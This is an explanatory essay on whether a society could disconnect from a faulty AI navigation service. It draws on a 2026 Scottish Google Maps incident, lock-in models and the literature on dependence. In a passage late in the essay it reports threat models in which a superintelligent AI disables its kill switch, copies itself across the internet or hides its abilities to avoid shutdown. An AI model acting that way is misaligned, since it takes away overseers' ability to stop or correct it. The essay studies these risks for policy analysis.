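# Could a society disconnect from a faulty AI system it relies on for navigation and daily tasks?

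## What would be switched off, by whom and for how long

A navigation app locates a phone, suggests a route to its owner's destination, and revises the route as traffic changes. Delivery companies and other businesses build their own services on the same maps and time estimates. Since late 2025, Google Maps has also had a conversational AI assistant that answers questions and does small tasks. Disconnecting from a service like this means deliberately stopping it, or one layer of it, for a whole population of users. Whether a society could do that if the service went wrong is a practical question, and it bears on an older argument that people can come to rely on a machine so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm.

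Suppose most drivers in a country use the same navigation app, and one Friday it starts sending them down roads that can't handle the traffic. Lorries block each other in narrow lanes, and ambulances get stuck behind them. The app still loads normally, gives directions and shows arrival times. By Sunday, a minister wants it turned off.

A small version of this happened in Perthshire, Scotland, in September 2026. Google Maps showed the A9, the main road, as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry when it was open, and sent drivers onto the U163, a single-track road without built passing places. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, which relays BBC reporting, describes camper vans, a coach and a towed boat on the lane. One resident took 45 minutes to make a ten-minute drive, and her parents stayed home from Friday on. Drivers reversed and pulled into fields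 to let each other by, according to the Slovenian outlet 24ur in *Navigacija jih je zavedla*. Transport Scotland, the road authority, posted on X that the A9 was open. Google eventually removed the false closures and blamed a technical problem. Unlike anyone in Perthshire, the imaginary minister has to turn the app off, which could mean at least four different things.

### How many people use these apps

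Google Maps has more than 2 billion users, according to *Google overhauls its Maps app, adding in more AI features* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WTOP News. Search Engine World's *Google Maps The Latest to Pass 2 Billion Monthly Users* traces that figure to a quarterly report by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The European numbers are more detailed because EU law requires large platforms to publish them. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) reports a monthly average of 289.9 million signed-in accounts and 201.3 million signed-out sessions for Google Maps from July to December 2024. The EU had about 449 million inhabitants, or roughly 65 signed-in accounts for every 100 people. Germany had 59.1 million accounts, France 49.8 million and Italy 41.4 million. Google warns that it may count the same person many times,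 and the 900,000 accounts it lists for Luxembourg exceed the country's population.

Waze, a navigation app that Google also owns, had 50.5 million accounts and sessions in the same period. Tar reported in *Waze might be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* (March 2026) that Waze's latest figures exceeded the threshold for the EU's strictest platform rules, and that Google disputes that those rules fit Waze. Apple publishes nothing comparable. It told the European Commission (2025) that Apple Maps met the thresholds of a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which presumes a service to be an important gateway at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission accepted Apple's argument that Apple Maps is not such a gateway (*Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). The public version of the ruling gives the number of users only as ">45 million",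 as AppleInsider pointed out.

None of these counts measures dependence, which is how much worse off users would be without the service, given the alternatives available at the time. They do show that an alternative may belong to the same company, since Google owns both Google Maps and Waze.

### The layers of the service

Satellite positioning is the lowest layer of phone navigation. The phone times radio signals from several satellites and calculates its position from them. This requires geometry and accurate clocks, but no machine learning. Governments run the satellites, and a map company cannot switch them off. The United States runs GPS, the EU runs Galileo, Russia runs GLONASS and China runs BeiDou.

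The map is the next layer up. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, describes a worldwide network with hundreds of millions of nodes and edges, in which each node is a stretch of road and each edge a permitted turn. Each stretch has data attached, such as its length, speed limit and surface. After an earlier case of phantom closures, on German motorways in May 2025, Google said that its traffic information came from public authorities, outside suppliers and users' reports, but Clubic notes that it never said which of them had failed. Drivers send in more than 10 million reports a day of problems such as roadworks and crashes, according to Daniel (2026) in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*. Machine learning plays a minor part in this layer. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, analyses street-level and aerial photographs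 to identify landmarks and central reservations.

Live traffic data comes from users' phones. Khaberni explains that Google collects the phones' positions and speeds anonymously and colours a road red on the map when the phones on it move slowly. Daniel puts the flow at over 5 million traffic updates a second. Because the app's users supply this data, a country that stopped the app for a month would presumably have sparse traffic data on the day it came back.

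*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned system that predicts how long a trip will take on a route another system has already proposed. The prediction system divides roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres on average and joins about 20 of these into a "supersegment". A graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected points, predicts the travel time over each supersegment for a driver who enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. To time a whole trip, the system takes the prediction for entering the first supersegment now, uses it to work out when the driver will reach the next one, interpolates between the forecasts for that moment, and repeats this up to the destination. The inputs are speeds from roughly the last half hour and averages for that time of day over the past 17 weeks.

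Route choice also relies on learning, though less obviously. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how to infer drivers' preferences from real trips, such as how much extra distance they will accept to avoid a hill, a bad surface or a jam. Each move from one stretch of road to the next gets a score $r(s_i, s_{i+1})$, which is zero or negative. Google can compute all the scores offline and store them in a database. When a driver asks for directions, an ordinary graph search finds the path with the highest total, $\sum r(s_i, s_{i+1})$. A forbidden move scores minus infinity. A road falsely marked as closed presumably gets a similar score, so a false closure on the A9 would lead the search to route everyone off it, even if the search itself was working correctly.

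*DuETA* (2022) describes a system at the Chinese service Baidu Maps that, like Google's, handles the candidate routes and the travel-time estimate as separate steps.

The newest layer is the assistant. *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini* (Moore, 2025) announced a version that drivers talk to, which finds stops along the way and can add events to a calendar. Google extended it to walkers and cyclists in January 2026 (*Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling*, 2026). In March Google added a three-dimensional driving view and Ask Maps, which answers questions about places. Google told the Associated Press that its guardrails were now strong enough to keep Gemini from inventing destinations. By August Ask Maps could fill a food order for the user to review (Daniel, 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*). *If you're planning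 a holiday trip, Google Maps wants to help* (Diaz, 2026) reported in November that it could build day-by-day schedules for a trip. The assistant is the easiest layer to do without for basic navigation, since people got directions from Google Maps for about twenty years before it arrived.

There is decent evidence that the upper layers can be switched off separately. When Google hid live traffic in Israel in October 2023, its apps still gave directions and arrival times that took traffic into account (Fortune, 2023). *It's not just you* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a July 2026 bug that removed the traffic colours on phones and desktops while road closures and route calculation still worked.

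Faults can cross these divisions, though. An error in the map data passes up into the route, the arrival time and whatever the assistant tells the driver, so turning off the assistant would not have helped the people on the U163.

### Four meanings of "switch it off"

| What the minister might mean | What stops | What still works | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back an update | The latest version of a model, feature or batch of map data | The whole app, in an older state | The company |
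| Disable one function | For example, the traffic display or the assistant | Maps, positions, directions | The company, sometimes at a government's or army's request; each user, for optional features |
| Withdraw one provider | One company's app across the country | Rival apps | The company; a government, if its law lets it give orders to the company, the app stores or the network operators |
| Cut the network or the satellite signal | Live data, or satellite positioning, for every provider at once | Paper maps and road signs; downloaded maps too, if only the network is down | Network operators, for data; the states that run the satellites; an army with jammers, locally |

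The measures lower in the table affect more people who had nothing to do with the fault. Cutting mobile data to stop a bad route also keeps drivers from looking up a better one, and jamming satellite signals would leave ambulances as well as coaches without satellite positioning.

Two of the learned layers have known predecessors to roll back to. Before the neural network, Google timed trips with linear regression on single road segments, and Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report that the new model cut badly wrong arrival times by more than 40% in cities like Sydney. For route choice, the learned scores reproduced the driver's exact route in 49.6% of cases in worldwide tests, against 42.8% for a hand-tuned formula based on travel time and penalties. Going back to the older methods would therefore make the app worse but still usable. However, both papers are a few years old, and neither shows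 that Google keeps the old systems in working order. Rolling back the model also wouldn't help if the fault were in the data, as it seems to have been in Scotland.

Companies have disabled functions of their own map services before, sometimes at the request of others. Google turned off the live traffic layer for Ukraine in February 2022, according to Reuters' *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (2022). Silicon UK's *Google Disables Ukraine Live Traffic Data* reported that Google had first consulted regional authorities, among others. Google also turned off live traffic data in Israel and Gaza at the Israeli military's request, according to Gizmodo's *Google Maps Disables Live Traffic Data in Israel and Gaza*, which cited Bloomberg. Apple did the same at the military's request, according to Zeff's *Apple & Google disable maps features in Israel & Gaza* (2023).

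Transport Scotland had far fewer options. It could warn drivers, but Clubic concludes that no Scottish authority can prevent the next such error. A local campaigner says Google fixed the fault after a member of her group contacted the Google Maps team in London. If she is right, the fix that weekend may have depended on someone knowing whom to contact rather than on an emergency switch.

Users can also close the app, and the link between Ask Maps and Gmail stays off unless they turn it on. But each user's choice applies only to that user. If the residents along the U163 had deleted Google Maps from every phone in the village, the coach would still have come.

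The length of the stop matters as much as its scope. A rollback or a disabled function can end as soon as engineers have a repair. Android Authority's *Google Maps has fixed its traffic glitch* (2026) appeared the day after the July bug made news, and warned that some users might wait a few more hours for the fix. The withdrawal of a provider could last for months or have no end date. The fallback, or whatever replaces the service while it is off, has to work for that long. Road signs and a passenger with a good memory can get a driver through a day, but a courier firm facing a year without maps would need a different fallback.

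### Noticing the fault

In an outage, a service stops or loses a function without anyone having decided that it should. In a malfunction, the service keeps running but gives wrong or harmful results. An outage is obvious to someone whose app won't open, but people have to notice a malfunction, and then enough of them have to agree that it is one.

Drivers on the A9 could not easily tell that the warning was wrong, because their screens showed a closed road and a detour, just as they would for a real closure. The people with the best evidence of the fault lived along the detour and weren't using the app. A fault may also affect only some areas. In October 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) described warnings that stayed on the map for hours or days after they should have expired, apparently only in certain areas, such as Chicago. An outage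 can also mislead drivers. When the traffic colours vanished in July, a jammed road looked like a clear one.

People could at least agree that there was a fault on the A9, because the road was open and the road authority knew it. A fault in the learned scores would be much harder to identify. Even the best model in Google's tests failed to match the driver's exact route about half the time, so a single odd route doesn't prove there is a fault. And a shortcut that saves ten thousand drivers two minutes each but fills a village with traffic may be a malfunction to the villagers and a success to the drivers. Someone has to decide whether it is a fault before anyone switches the system off, and the app keeps giving directions in the meantime.

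### A switch and a way back

Every layer described above can be switched off. Practical reversibility also requires that a society can undo a delegation in time and with losses it can bear. A minister may have the legal power to ban an app but lack practical reversibility if the ban would strand ambulances or the order would take a month to draft.

The evidence therefore has to cover three questions. Can anyone stop the service, and at which layer? What losses would stopping it cause, who would bear them, and how would they grow the longer the stop lasted? Would the people in charge stop it in time? In Perthshire the first two were easy to answer, since Google could delete the false closures and can hardly have lost anything by doing so. The trouble still lasted from Friday to Monday, and some users were reporting problems in the area days after Google announced the fix.

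## The argument that dependence takes away the off switch

Google could delete the false closures in Perthshire because nobody relied on them. The older argument concerns the opposite case, in which so many people and businesses rely on a faulty system that stopping it would do more damage than those in charge will accept. The off switch still works, and the system doesn't prevent anyone from using it, but using it does more damage as reliance grows. Writers have made versions of this argument since the 1860s, and they disagree about what keeps people from switching the system off.

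### From Butler to Bostrom

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, calling for the destruction of every machine. He expected readers to object that this was impossible, and replied that if so, people had already become the machines' servants. His satirical novel *Erewhon*, published nine years later, describes a country that gave up most of its machinery after reading a professor's treatise on the danger. The professor imagines people losing every machine, even their knives and clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more, and concludes that "we should become extinct in six weeks". He therefore rules out getting rid of all machinery, but wants people to destroy whatever they can spare before their dependence gets worse. His six-week estimate depends on people losing the knowledge as well as the machines, since with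 the knowledge they could start rebuilding.

The Erewhonians do ban machines, but they find agreeing on which ones at least as hard as living without them. They argue for several years, and the last dispute is over the mangle, a device for pressing laundry that washerwomen use a great deal. They settle on banning everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle. Butler then mentions that civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country.

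In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), most of humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Early in the last part, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, which removes a fallback years before anyone wants it. Few people mind, because advanced thinkers already considered such visits foolish. Then the Machine starts to malfunction. A woman who lectures on music complains that the recordings have become imperfect, and a committee tells her that it will forward her complaint "in its turn". Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) points out that people come to accept the bad music, along with smelly bathwater and faulty poetry, much as they had accepted "good enough" everywhere else. Nobody alive now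 understands the Machine as a whole. The repair system breaks down too, and finally everything stops and the people underground die. Nobody ever tries to turn the Machine off, so the story is about a long malfunction followed by an outage.

In *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the fear that technology has got out of control, Langdon Winner (1977) proposed a response he called "epistemological luddism". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and "epistemological" means the aim is knowledge. People would unplug a technology for a while to learn what had come to rely on it, then decide whether they wanted it back. Nordmann reads the proposal primarily as a thought experiment, and stresses that Winner didn't want anyone to wreck infrastructure and saw no way back to nature. Bennett, in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, finds an early hint of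 the idea in a 1972 essay in which Winner attacked the technology assessment movement as unable to deal with the deepest questions.

Winner also tried the idea on a small scale. For years he asked his students to pick a technology they depended on every day, do without it for a week and write down what happened. A student could learn something about personal dependence this way, but one who gave up a navigation app could still ask a friend to look up directions, which wouldn't work if a minister turned the app off for everyone.

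The best-known academic version of this problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, other technologies and businesses have adjusted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults would show quickly and cost little to correct, so he thought people could address dependence at the design stage.

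In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a darker version of the argument to a large audience in a *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In it, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and by then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". People drift into this dependence through choices that each look sensible, and the passage expressly rules out both a deliberate handover of power and a seizure of power by the machines. Joy learned only on turning the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy condemned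 him but still found some merit in the reasoning.

In a 2015 TED talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that shutting off a dangerous computer might be hard once people had grown dependent on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. His question combines two separate obstacles, since the internet has no single switch and people also depend on it. Only the second applies to Google Maps, which has an owner who can presumably turn it off.

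### The premises, one at a time

These texts together supply an argument with five premises:

1. People delegate a task to a system because it helps them.
2. Their fallbacks and skills then decay, while others build new systems on top of the first one.
3. The cost of stopping the system therefore rises.
4. Serious faults show only after this has happened.
5. The people who would have to stop the system can't agree to do so, or won't bear the cost.

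The conclusion is that a society would have an off switch but not use it. If any premise fails for a given service, the society might still be able to stop that service.

One objection to the first premise is that people who use an app because it helps them should drop it once it stops helping, without a minister having to do anything. This only works when the users are the ones who suffer. If the app saves drivers two minutes each by sending them through someone else's village, they have no reason to drop it. Competition can also keep people using a system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that firms that refuse to rely on AI will fall behind those that accept it, so managers will adopt it whether or not they trust it. A courier firm that gave up live navigation alone would presumably lose customers to its rivals. If a government took navigation away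 from every courier firm at once, though, all their vans would be slower and none would lose ground to the others. Competition therefore explains why firms don't give up the system one by one, but it is a weaker reason to expect that a general stop would ruin them.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that people can switch to rival providers. A driver can install another app in a few minutes, and companies maintain these fallbacks at their own expense because they want the customers. Unlike Forster's characters, who had only one Machine, a phone user may have several map apps to choose from, and the objection is strong in that case.

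Being able to switch to a rival service helps less when the rivals share the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a survey of possible routes to catastrophe, distinguish two ways that several services can fail together. In a common-mode failure, one weakness affects them all at once, while in propagation, the failure of one service brings down the next. Two map apps that took road closures from the same faulty feed would have a common-mode failure, so a driver who switched from one to the other would see the same false closure. A business that has built its software on one company's maps also finds it harder to switch than an ordinary driver does. Switching between apps doesn't preserve skills either, and someone who has used three apps may be no better at reading a paper map than someone who has used one. So competition mostly protects users against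 the loss of one company's service, and much less against a fault in shared data or the loss of the mobile network.

Going without the app should do less harm on the hundredth day than on the first, because people start adapting once the service has actually stopped. Drivers learn the main routes, radio stations read out more traffic news, and firms buy maps and put their most experienced people on the phones. The third premise, under which the harm from stopping only increases, does not account for this adaptation.

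Both claims can be true, because they concern different periods. The cost of stopping a service may rise over the years people use it, then fall in the weeks after it goes off. But the most expensive period comes first. In an invented example, a faulty app costs a country £1 million a day in accidents and lost time. Stopping it would cost £3 million a day for the first week and £0.5 million a day after that, once people had adapted. If engineers can repair the fault in a week, waiting costs £7 million and stopping costs £21 million, so the minister should wait. If they need ten weeks, waiting costs £70 million and stopping costs £52.5 million. The two options break even at five weeks. If the engineers report every Monday that they need one more week, waiting will look cheaper each time, and after ten weeks the minister will have chosen the more expensive option even though each calculation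 was correct.

Adaptation also depends on how long people expect the outage to last. A firm that thinks the app will be back on Monday won't retrain its drivers, and may leave the parcels in the warehouse. If the people who knew how to plan routes by hand have retired, adapting could take much longer.

A software engineer would object to the fourth premise by saying that most faults show up quickly and the company can repair them while the service runs, so there is no need to disconnect it. Collingridge was writing before companies could change a product on a billion phones overnight. The Perthshire closures were corrected while the service ran, and most navigation faults probably are too.

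A fault gets repaired only if someone can find it, has the means to correct it and wants to. Complaints to Forster's committee go into a queue, and nobody acts on them. Where a village sees too much traffic, a company may see no fault and so nothing to repair. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people usually detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene, though automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. They add that stopping a system late prevents further harm but doesn't undo earlier harm. This evidence supports the premise that *some* serious faults appear late and are hard to repair, which is narrower than Collingridge's premise. The narrower premise is enough for the argument, but it limits the argument to a small class of faults.

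A government that had refused to switch off an app might do so within hours of a bad accident. Anyone who assumes officials will stay passive while the harm mounts has to explain why. A government could also put in writing, ahead of time, who may stop the service and under what conditions, so that nobody has to win that debate during a crisis.

The reply is that a disaster changes minds most readily when people can see it and agree on its cause. Ten extra deaths over a year, caused by slightly worse routes, may never make the news. The members of a society also have different interests in whether a system is stopped. Anyone who would lose a livelihood or just a convenience has a reason to oppose stopping it, as Butler's washerwomen did. A government can override these people, but it has to want to, and it may reasonably doubt that the fault is bad enough until a disaster does the damage that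 the switch was supposed to prevent.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. The growing disruption from a shutdown deters the people in charge only while they believe it would be worse than the harm of leaving the system on. A bad enough fault would still justify a very disruptive shutdown. The argument therefore better explains why a society might tolerate a moderately harmful system for years than why it would let an obviously catastrophic one run.

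### Dependence without a hostile machine

Dependence is only one of six properties that can make a system hard to unplug. The other five are:

- Rapidity: the system gains power or does its damage faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its growing power, or the harm it is doing, until late.
- Robustness: the system runs in many places with backups, so stopping one part leaves the rest going.
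- Defence: the system, or someone acting for it, can fight a shutdown. The means range from weapons and hacking to lawyers and public relations.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself or grows, as a computer virus does, or as a company does when it enters new lines of business.

These properties come in degrees, and any one of them may be enough if it is strong. A navigation service is probably quite robust, because engineers add backups to keep it running when a machine fails. It is also somewhat imperceptible, as the drivers on the A9 found, and it has lawful defences, since its owner can hire lawyers and lobbyists. But it isn't designed to copy itself onto other people's servers.

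Much of the technical work on shutting down AI concerns whether a capable system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since a system usually can't achieve a goal while switched off. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), lists several obstacles to unplugging a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. The AI might disable its own kill switch, spread copies of itself across the internet or hide its abilities until it is too late. The article also mentions AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where a shutdown could be ruinously expensive. Unlike the others, this last obstacle doesn't require the AI to have a goal, so even a very simple program would create the same problem if enough of a country depended on it.

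Evidence about navigation apps is relevant to a society's dependence on an AI system, but hardly at all to the system's ability to resist a shutdown. If Britain managed a month without Google Maps, we would still know little about whether anyone could stop a system that was copying itself to avoid being shut down. Engineers could also build an AI that never resists a shutdown command, and a government might still depend on it too heavily to give the command.

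Lawmakers have mostly focused on the switch itself. Druzin and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which provides that people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems can halt them with a stop button or something similar. That category covers safety components used in managing road traffic, though an ordinary navigation app probably falls outside it. Druzin and colleagues also cite a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to be able to shut them down fully. Its drafters evidently saw that using a working switch could still be disruptive, because the same clause would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But it would not have required them to prepare for that disruption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

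Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six inputs: whether people can locate the harmful process, whether they can see what it is doing, whether anyone has the authority to act, whether the relevant parts can be isolated, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether independent fallbacks exist. They don't specify the function or measure its inputs, so it works as a checklist. In Perthshire, the weak point was authority, since Transport Scotland had none over the map.

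The checklist does raise a useful point about fallbacks. Extra copies of a service can keep it running through a fault, but if they contain the same fault, they also make the service harder to stop. If a backup data centre runs the same bad map, a minister has to switch that off too. A paper map or a dispatcher who knows the city can keep ambulances moving during a disconnection, provided that someone has kept the map current and the dispatcher employed. Sienicki and Sienicki think societies can reduce dependence through fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures, and they say that losing control through dependence isn't inevitable.

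### Collapse, or a stop that comes too late

Hendrycks and colleagues make a much stronger claim under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement". In their account, AI systems start by writing emails and handling paperwork, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complex for any person. Each step makes the next more necessary, because people need more AI to keep up with the operations AI already runs. By then, people can't separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI "without risking collapse". They have also lost the skills they would need to take over again, so they would lose their livelihoods if they switched the systems off.

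This is a forecast, and the passage gives no estimate of the cost and no example of an AI system that has reached this stage. It mainly compares such a system to power grids, which people can't shut off without immense costs. That is true, but a society can bear immense costs without collapsing. A country could lose a great deal of money in a month without electronic navigation and still feed its people, treat the sick and hold elections. Supporting the strong claim requires showing that essential functions would fail and not recover because fallbacks couldn't take over in time.

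Dependence on AI for navigation alone seems unlikely to make disconnection impossible. People drove lorries and ambulances across countries for decades before smartphones existed, and the roads still have signs. But those drivers had road atlases and dispatchers who had spent years learning a city, and a country couldn't restore those quickly. Their experience shows that a society can function without the service, but we can't infer much from it about how disruptive it would be to give the service up now. The claim that a society couldn't disconnect would be more plausible if several services failed together, such as navigation, payments and communications, because each is part of the fallback for the others.

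A weaker claim is that people could stop the system and survive, but would do it too late to avoid serious harm. This could happen if dependence made stopping disruptive enough that officials waited for more evidence or for a planned repair. The claim needs a standard for "too late", because with hindsight almost every decision to stop something looks late. A fair test would measure how long the people in charge took to stop the system once they had enough information to see that carrying on would do more harm than stopping.

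Evidence on the strong claim includes estimates of the harm a long outage would cause and records of how fast people adapt. Testing the weak claim requires knowing when the fault began, when someone in authority knew about it, and when the system stopped. A society could cope well without the system and still be slow to shut it off.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, consumers, soldiers and voters. As AI systems take over those roles, they argue, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. They think this can happen without any AI seizing power and may become effectively irreversible. The off-switch argument is that people will need the machines too much to stop them, while Kulveit and colleagues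 worry that institutions will stop needing people. The two problems could reinforce each other, since citizens with less influence would find it harder to get a harmful system switched off. But a country can depend heavily on a map app while its voters keep all their power, so evidence of dependence isn't by itself evidence of disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to scenarios of this kind. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out negative feedback, in which people notice a change, dislike it and organise against it. Their society therefore slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People's reactions also depend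 partly on what they believe is happening. His example is a solvent bank that fails because its customers think it is about to. Similarly, public alarm about an AI service might grow well before the service did much damage.

This is a good objection to the fifth premise, and it applies to the off-switch argument as much as to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Anyone who forecasts that a switch will go unused has to explain what the people who want to use it will be doing. But the objection doesn't settle whether those people would succeed. Jedlička's list of neglected social mechanisms includes lock-in and people's attachment to AI systems, and both make it more likely that the system stays on. Opposition also doesn't guarantee that a society will correct the problem quickly or without serious harm, since the Erewhonians' conflict over their machines nearly ruined them.

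Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists dependence as one of 15 pathways by which governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, he expects the visible downsides of restraint to grow, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. He rates this pathway as difficult to reverse, a step below those he considers almost impossible to reverse, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He also thinks dependence and the political influence of AI companies would make each other worse.

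Barnett, however, distinguishes halting the development of more powerful AI from halting the services people already use. The regime he describes would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but let existing systems keep running unless they were catastrophically dangerous. People could still use their maps and office assistants. This would avoid much of the disruption that the strong claim relies on, at least for governments worried about the next generation of models.

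The separation doesn't help the minister with a faulty app, because the trouble comes from the service already in use. It also fails if a dangerous model is already running, or if governments don't trust the methods for monitoring AI chips. In the second case, Barnett writes, states might as a last resort power down the chips so inspectors can check them, which would also shut off the services.

He also warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, so he wants them to act early. Dependence on a navigation service is also hard to measure in advance. A short, planned disconnection of the kind Winner proposed would give a government some idea of it, but a weekend's trial would mostly measure the disruption of the first days and would miss the slower adaptation and damage.

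## Models of lock-in and lost skill

Suppose a navigation app is worth 10 units a day to a country, and a fault that sends drivers down bad roads reduces that value to 7. The country should switch the app off only if the fallback is worth more than 7. If the fallback is a mixture of road signs, old atlases and a weaker rival app, worth 4 in total, the country should keep using the faulty app until engineers repair it.

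The calculation changes if the fault could also cause a rare disaster, such as every ambulance in a city taking the same flooded road. The expected daily loss is the harm from the disaster multiplied by its daily chance of happening. With a fallback worth 4, switching off is better once that expected loss exceeds 3. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 a day, the harm would have to exceed 3,000, which is 300 days of the app's full value. The minister would also have trouble estimating the chance from experience, because even at that level of risk there is a nearly even chance that two years would pass without a disaster.

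In symbols, let $V$ be the daily value of the working service, $L$ the daily loss from the ordinary fault, $p$ the daily chance of a disaster, $C$ its cost, and $F$ the daily value of the fallback. Switching off pays when

$$L + pC > V - F.$$

The left side is the harm from keeping the service on. The right side is dependence.

Years of reliance can raise $V$, because couriers and taxi firms build their own services on the app. They can also lower $F$, because atlases go out of date and dispatchers retire. If $V$ rises to 12 and $F$ falls to 2, the expected disaster loss must exceed 7, up from 3, to justify switching off. An expected loss of 5 would have justified a shutdown in the earlier years but no longer does. A minister who leaves the app running at that point is choosing reasonably, because a shutdown would do more harm than it is expected to prevent. If anyone made a mistake, it was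 in letting the fallback decay.

Dependence hinders disconnection only when the gap between the service and the fallback grows faster than the harm. Popularity alone doesn't have this effect. If the number of users doubles and every quantity in the condition doubles with it, the answer stays the same. Some harms also grow faster than the number of users, so a more popular app can be more worth switching off. For example, ten diverted cars are only a nuisance in a narrow lane that a thousand would block completely.

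The condition also leaves out the extra cost of the first days after a stop, such as printing maps and training staff. With that cost included, stopping is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise last beyond a break-even point, which was five weeks in the earlier example.

### Staying because everyone else stays

The value of a fallback can depend on how many people use it. A rival app with few users has little traffic data, so it may be a poor alternative for a driver who switches alone but a good one if the whole country switches. Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning that the more people adopt something, the more it is worth to the next person.

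In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, through luck or a small event such as a dog running into the road, everyone else chooses it too. The winning side needn't be the better one, and paying a few drivers to switch afterwards would do no good.

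Arthur's formal model has two technologies and two types of adopter, each with a natural preference for one of them. For example, if the first type values technology A 3 points above technology B, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, people of this type will choose B once it is more than 30 adopters ahead. People arrive in random order, so the lead fluctuates until it eventually passes the limit for one type or the other. From then on both types choose the same technology, and its lead only grows. Arthur shows that with steadily increasing returns one technology takes the whole market with probability one, though nobody can predict which. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

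His adopters choose once and keep what they chose, but a driver can switch apps at any time, so a simpler example fits navigation better. Suppose a share $s$ of drivers use a faulty app and the rest use its rival. The faulty app is worth $2 + 6s$ a day to each of its users, and the rival is worth $4 + 6(1 - s)$ to each of its own. With the same share of drivers, the rival would be worth 2 more a day because it doesn't have the fault.

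| Share on the faulty app | Value of the faulty app | Value of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 67% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 0% | 2 | 10 |

When everyone uses the faulty app, each driver gets 8. A driver who switches alone gets 4, so nobody switches, even though each would get 10 if they all switched together. The two apps are worth the same at the tipping point, $s = 2/3$. Once more than a third of drivers have switched, the rest gain by following them. If fewer have switched, those who did gain by going back.

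A government could pay people to switch, but a payment of 1 a day would persuade nobody, since a lone switcher would get 5, compared with 8 for staying. A payment above 4 would move everybody, and the government could stop paying once a third of drivers had left. Arthur finds the same jump in his own model, where small subsidies can't revive the excluded technology but large ones can drive out the dominant one.

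Switching off the faulty app would also solve this problem, because everyone would leave it at the same time. No driver will quit the app on their own, yet the country gains 2 per driver per day when the minister removes it. So if people won't give up a service individually, that is poor evidence that a society couldn't give it up.

The rival is worth 10 only when it has everyone's data and enough computers to serve them. It would get live speeds from its new users on the first day. But Google's system for predicting travel times also uses averages from the past 17 weeks, and a rival built the same way might not have good past data for quieter roads. The minister also has to know that the rival doesn't share the fault.

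Sharing the traffic data would remove the lock-in without any shutdown. If both apps could draw on every driver's phone, the faulty one would be worth 8 and the rival 10 however many drivers used each, and drivers would leave the faulty one on their own. The lock-in also holds only if everyone's data adds more than 2 to an app's value. The 6 in the example is invented, and the real benefit may level off quickly as more drivers join, since the thousandth phone on a road probably adds little to the data from the first hundred. Arthur notes that when returns level off, two technologies can share a market.

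### The typewriter and its critics

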